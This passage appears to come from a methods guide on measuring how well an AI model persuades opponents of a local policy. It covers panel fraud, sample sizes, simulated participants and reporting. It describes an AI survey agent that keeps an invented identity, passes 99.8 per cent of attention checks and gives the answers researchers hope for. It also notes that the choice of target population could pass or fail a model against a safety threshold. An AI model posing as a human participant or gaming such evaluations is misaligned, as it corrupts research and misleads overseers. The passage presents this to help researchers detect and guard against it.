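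As a check, the team can ask a factual question in both surveys, such as whether the participant owns a car. If well over 4 per cent of people contradict themselves, some are probably inventing their answers.

None of this helps if the panel company supplies the impostors. *Third Man Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Hampshire, reports that two American market research firms, Op4G and Slice, billed clients more than $10 million for work that included fabricated data. Their fake participants received instructions on how to answer screening questions and how long to spend on a survey. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) describes a psychologist who threw out his Op4G data and collected it all again. He had to repeat the work to learn that his main findings held. A team that recruits through two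 unrelated companies can at least check whether the two samples give similar results.

### Measuring side and strength

In the screening survey, participants rate the claim from 0 to 100 in three differently worded questions, and the average shows which side they are on. Three more questions measure how strongly they hold their view, one each for certainty, importance and identity. The team can then sort people into four groups by side and strength.

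| Group | Average support | Average strength |
|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents | Below 40 | 60 or more |
| Weak opponents | Below 40 | Below 60 |
| Neutral people | 40 to 60 | Any |
| Supporters | Above 60 | Any |

The delivery driver, with a support score of 20 and a strength score of 90, is a strong opponent. Someone with a support score of 5 and a strength score of 15 is a weak opponent, even though his support score is more extreme. The cut-offs are arbitrary, so the team should set them before collecting any data.

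The design should also analyze the three answers about attitude strength separately. Among the conspiracy believers in the 2024 study, importance predicted resistance and certainty did not, and averaging the two would have obscured that difference. A few questions about what people have done, such as joining a campaign or writing to the council, would show whether they act on their views. A short quiz on the arguments would help separate people who resist because they are committed from people who resist because they already know the arguments.

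The team then sets the same quota for each group. Without quotas, it would recruit plenty of supporters but too few strong opponents, so the effect on strong opponents, which it most wants to measure, would be estimated least precisely.

### The conversation and the follow-up

The main study has five steps:

1. Participants rate the claim again. This fresh baseline matters because of regression to the mean, which will already have moved many of the opponents' ratings back towards the middle.
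2. Within each of the four groups, a computer randomly assigns people to one of three *arms*: a conversation with the model, with a human persuader or with a chatbot that discusses something unrelated.
3. They chat for ten minutes, knowing that their partner may be an AI or a person and may argue for a point of view.
4. They rate the claim again, and the team corrects any false statement their partner made.
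5. They rate the claim once more after a month. The team then sends everyone a full debriefing, including those who ignored the last survey.

The team keeps everyone in the group assigned from the screening survey, even if their fresh baseline answer would place them elsewhere. Someone who screened as a strong opponent but now answers 45 may have misread the question the first time. If the team dropped people like her, it would be selecting for extreme answers again.

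Comparing the model with the unrelated chat measures its total effect, and comparing it with the human arm measures how much it adds to what a campaigner could already do. The human arm needs a few dozen persuaders, because with three or four, one unusually persuasive person could determine the result.

Delaying the full debriefing is easier to justify here than in most studies, because the claim is harmless and the team has already corrected any errors. Before random assignment, the team could also ask people whether they would choose to discuss the policy, as in the choice-and-assignment design for chatbot users.

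### How many people it takes

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each arm:

n per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, and δ is the smallest effect the team wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of size δ. If σ is 20 points and δ is 5, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 400 ÷ 25, or about 251 people per arm.

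The follow-up needs far more participants. In the experiments on British policy, 36 per cent of the effect on one set of claims remained after a month. If the same share remained among strong opponents, the effect would fall from 5 points to 1.8. Detecting an effect of 1.8 points takes about 1,936 people per arm, because n is inversely proportional to the square of δ. If half the participants return, the team has to recruit 3,872 per arm.

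If one panel member in five is a strong opponent, the team must screen five people for each opponent it recruits. The table assumes that everyone the team invites takes part.

| Aim, among strong opponents | Recruited per arm | Screened for two arms | Screened for three arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an immediate effect of 5 points | 251 | 2,510 | 3,765 |
| Detect a lasting effect of 1.8 points | 3,872 | 38,720 | 58,080 |

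The immediate test is affordable, but a single panel may be too small for the follow-up. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of active Prolific workers in the United Kingdom at 53,504. The team would have to screen 72 per cent of them for a follow-up with two arms, and more workers than Prolific has in the country for one with three.

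The team could reduce these numbers by dropping the human arm from the follow-up or by paying more to get people to come back. A return rate of half is pessimistic compared with the 69 and 84 per cent in earlier studies, although committed opponents may be less willing to return than most. Adjusting for the fresh baseline also reduces the required sample, by 36 per cent if baseline and later ratings correlate at 0.6 within the group. Two arms would then need 24,780 people screened instead of 38,720. The correlation may be below 0.6 among strong opponents, because their ratings all start within a narrow range.

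Comparing groups also requires a large sample. To show that the model moves neutral people 5 points further than strong opponents, the team would need 502 people per arm in each group, because it is comparing two effects, each with its own error. With 251 per arm, it could easily detect an effect in one group but not the other without having good evidence that the groups differ.

### Participants who let a chatbot answer

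A participant can also pass the screening honestly and then use an AI to write their replies, so that the model is tested on another model.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in surveys on its own. It keeps to an invented identity, remembers its earlier answers and types with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. It could also infer what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that confirmed it. In a persuasion study, such an agent might report a change of opinion because that was the expected result.

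In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object that completing one survey from a link is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that checks people's devices and monitors their behaviour across many studies. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Westwood showed that such agents can exist but did not show that panels are full of them.

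The available counts suggest that non-human responses are rare on the better panels. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers as probably not human, compared with about 16 per cent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood pointed out that nobody outside the company can test the tool.

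People who ask a chatbot for help are probably a bigger problem than fully automated participants. Sehgal and colleagues obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly, and matched them to 712,930 Prolific studies they had completed. ChatGPT had helped with only 1 per cent of the submissions, although 68 per cent of the participants had used it for a study at least once. More than half of the assisted submissions involved a subjective answer, such as an attitude. Researchers approved payment for 99.6 per cent of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly banned AI.

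Participants may use language models more in a written conversation than in the average study. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review, puts reported use at nearly a third in online work that involves a lot of text. In small surveys in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), reported use ranged from under 10 per cent on Prolific to over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Sehgal and colleagues may also have undercounted, because they couldn't see the other AI services that most of their participants used.

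Even a small share of AI participants could inflate the measured effect if they are easy to persuade. If real people move 5 points and AI participants move 60, the measured effect would be 5.6 points when 1 per cent of participants are AI and 10.5 points when 10 per cent are. In the second case, more than half of the effect would come from the AI participants.

The text of the answers is not enough to catch AI agents. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that the accuracy of existing text detectors fell towards chance when agents imitated a whole person, but that these agents still left traces in their behaviour. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes. A video question may also help, since *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test that 98 per cent of Prolific participants passed, compared with only 17 per cent of AI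 agents.

These checks fit best in the screening survey, which can include one open-ended question with keystroke recording. The team can then exclude suspicious accounts before assigning anyone to an arm. This should work quite well, because 5 per cent of the workers in Sehgal and colleagues' data produced 64 per cent of the assisted submissions.

Excluding people for pasting text during the conversation is riskier. Opponents who are losing an argument might ask a chatbot for help, while people chatting about cooking have no reason to. The exclusions would then remove stubborn opponents from the persuasive arms only, making persuasion look more effective. The team should publish the result with and without these people.

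Prolific invites only 13 per cent of the applicants on its waiting list, and 55 per cent of those invited pass its entry checks, so about 7 per cent get in. The people admitted are very likely to be real, but such strict screening may also make them less like everyone else.

### Can a model play the opponent?

Some researchers use AI participants on purpose. A simulated opponent costs very little, never drops out and needs no debriefing, so a team could test a new model on thousands of them overnight.

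Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, made language models try to persuade each other. The listening model rated its agreement from 1 to 5 before and after hearing arguments for a contested opinion or a false answer to a factual question. The result depended heavily on the listener, so an evaluator could make the same persuader look weak or strong by changing the listening model. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were about equally persuasive, but GPT-4o was over 50 per cent more resistant to misinformation.

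Bozdag and colleagues checked their method in two ways. Human readers of the transcripts judged whether the listening model supported the claim, opposed it or was neutral, and they agreed with the model's own answer 76 per cent of the time. The method also ranked three Claude models in the same order as Anthropic's 2024 study with human participants. This is some evidence that simulations can rank persuaders, but it doesn't show that a person would have changed their mind as much as the listening model did.

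Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared simulated participants with people more directly in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, using a framework they call PersuasionTrace. They tested a persuader that only repeated one sentence saying that the claim was true or that it was false. Ordinary language models playing the participant changed their beliefs more in response to this than to real arguments from GPT-5. One simulated participant's belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet rose from 3 to 92 out of 100. When the team ranked the repetitive persuader alongside five advanced models, it came first with one kind of simulated participant and second with another.

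The direction of the argument also affected the results. One simulated participant's support for restoring felons' voting rights rose from 1 out of 100 to 93 after it heard the case for doing so. When it started at 99 and heard the case against, it stayed at 99. Anyone relying on this simulation would conclude that opponents of restoring these rights are very easy to persuade and that supporters can't be persuaded.

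Moore and colleagues also built a more structured participant that uses a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked beliefs in which a change in one alters the probability of the others. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention spans supports the belief that social media make people stupid. The software breaks each message into separate claims, uses them to adjust the relevant beliefs, and then has a language model write a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

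This version ranked the repetitive persuader last. A language model acting as judge gave the version's behaviour 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for the ordinary simulations. But it was hardly better than the ordinary simulations at predicting people's final beliefs. In a test based on 76 people and a single claim, its average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.145 for the ordinary simulations.

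Shen and colleagues tested forecasts on a larger scale by asking advanced models to predict how much the study's 1,035 human participants had changed their beliefs. The correlation between predicted and actual change was about 0.3 to 0.5, and even at 0.5 the predictions account for only a quarter of the variation between people. Some models also consistently overestimated the change while others underestimated it, so an evaluator couldn't rely on them to estimate the size of an effect.

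Simulated opponents are useful for rehearsing a study, because they can reveal whether the model refuses its instructions, invents facts or breaks the chat software before real people take part. Their responses shouldn't replace those of real participants in the results, least of all for strong opponents. A model told to play the delivery driver has no real campaign to return to after the conversation, and neither Moore and colleagues nor Bozdag and colleagues compared simulated participants with people who were strongly committed to a view.

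### What to publish

The team should publish the effect in each group, with its margin of error, and the share of opponents who crossed the midpoint. The numbers below are invented. The figures in brackets are the share of opponents who crossed the midpoint in the unrelated-chat arm.

| Group | Model's effect, in points | Converted | Share of panel | Share of people who drive into the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
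| Strong opponents | 3 | 5% (2%) | 20% | 60% |
| Weak opponents | 14 | 41% (20%) | 20% | 15% |
| Neutral people | 12 | – | 20% | 10% |
| Supporters | 4 | – | 40% | 15% |

With 251 people per arm, each effect has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The model's true effect on strong opponents could be anywhere from slightly negative to 6.5 points, so the result would not justify reporting that the model "did not persuade" them.

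An average shift of 3 points could also mean that everyone moved 3 points, or that one person in ten moved 30 and the rest didn't move. The second possibility is more worrying if the danger is fraud or recruitment to a violent group, because persuading a few people is enough to cause harm. Moore and colleagues asked for a new rating after every message and found that about half of their participants barely moved, while the others moved a lot early on and then drifted partway back. The sample was small, and they caution that the split mostly reflects how far people moved overall. Their finding is still a good reason to publish the full distribution, including the share of people who moved 10 or 30 points in either direction. The unrelated-chat arm needs the same figures, because careless answers also produce large movements.

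The team should also publish how many people in each group it invited, how many started and how many finished. If 70 per cent of neutral people accept the invitation but only 30 per cent of strong opponents do, the opponents who accept may be the most open-minded in their group.

A single average is still useful for comparing models if the team states whose average it is. The four quotas are the same size, so the plain average across the study is 8.3 points, but this figure doesn't describe any real population. Weighting the groups by their share of the panel gives 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 14 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.4 × 4, or 7.4. Among people who drive into the centre, the average is 5.7.

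To get the weights, the team has to ask a random sample of the target population which side they are on and how strongly they feel, because no census records this for car-free streets. The calculation also assumes that strong opponents on the panel respond like strong opponents elsewhere. That may be wrong, since Coppock's policy professionals moved less than online workers from the same party. The team should choose the target population before it sees any results. Otherwise, if a developer's safety threshold were 7 points, the team could pass or fail the same model by choosing either drivers or panel members as the target.
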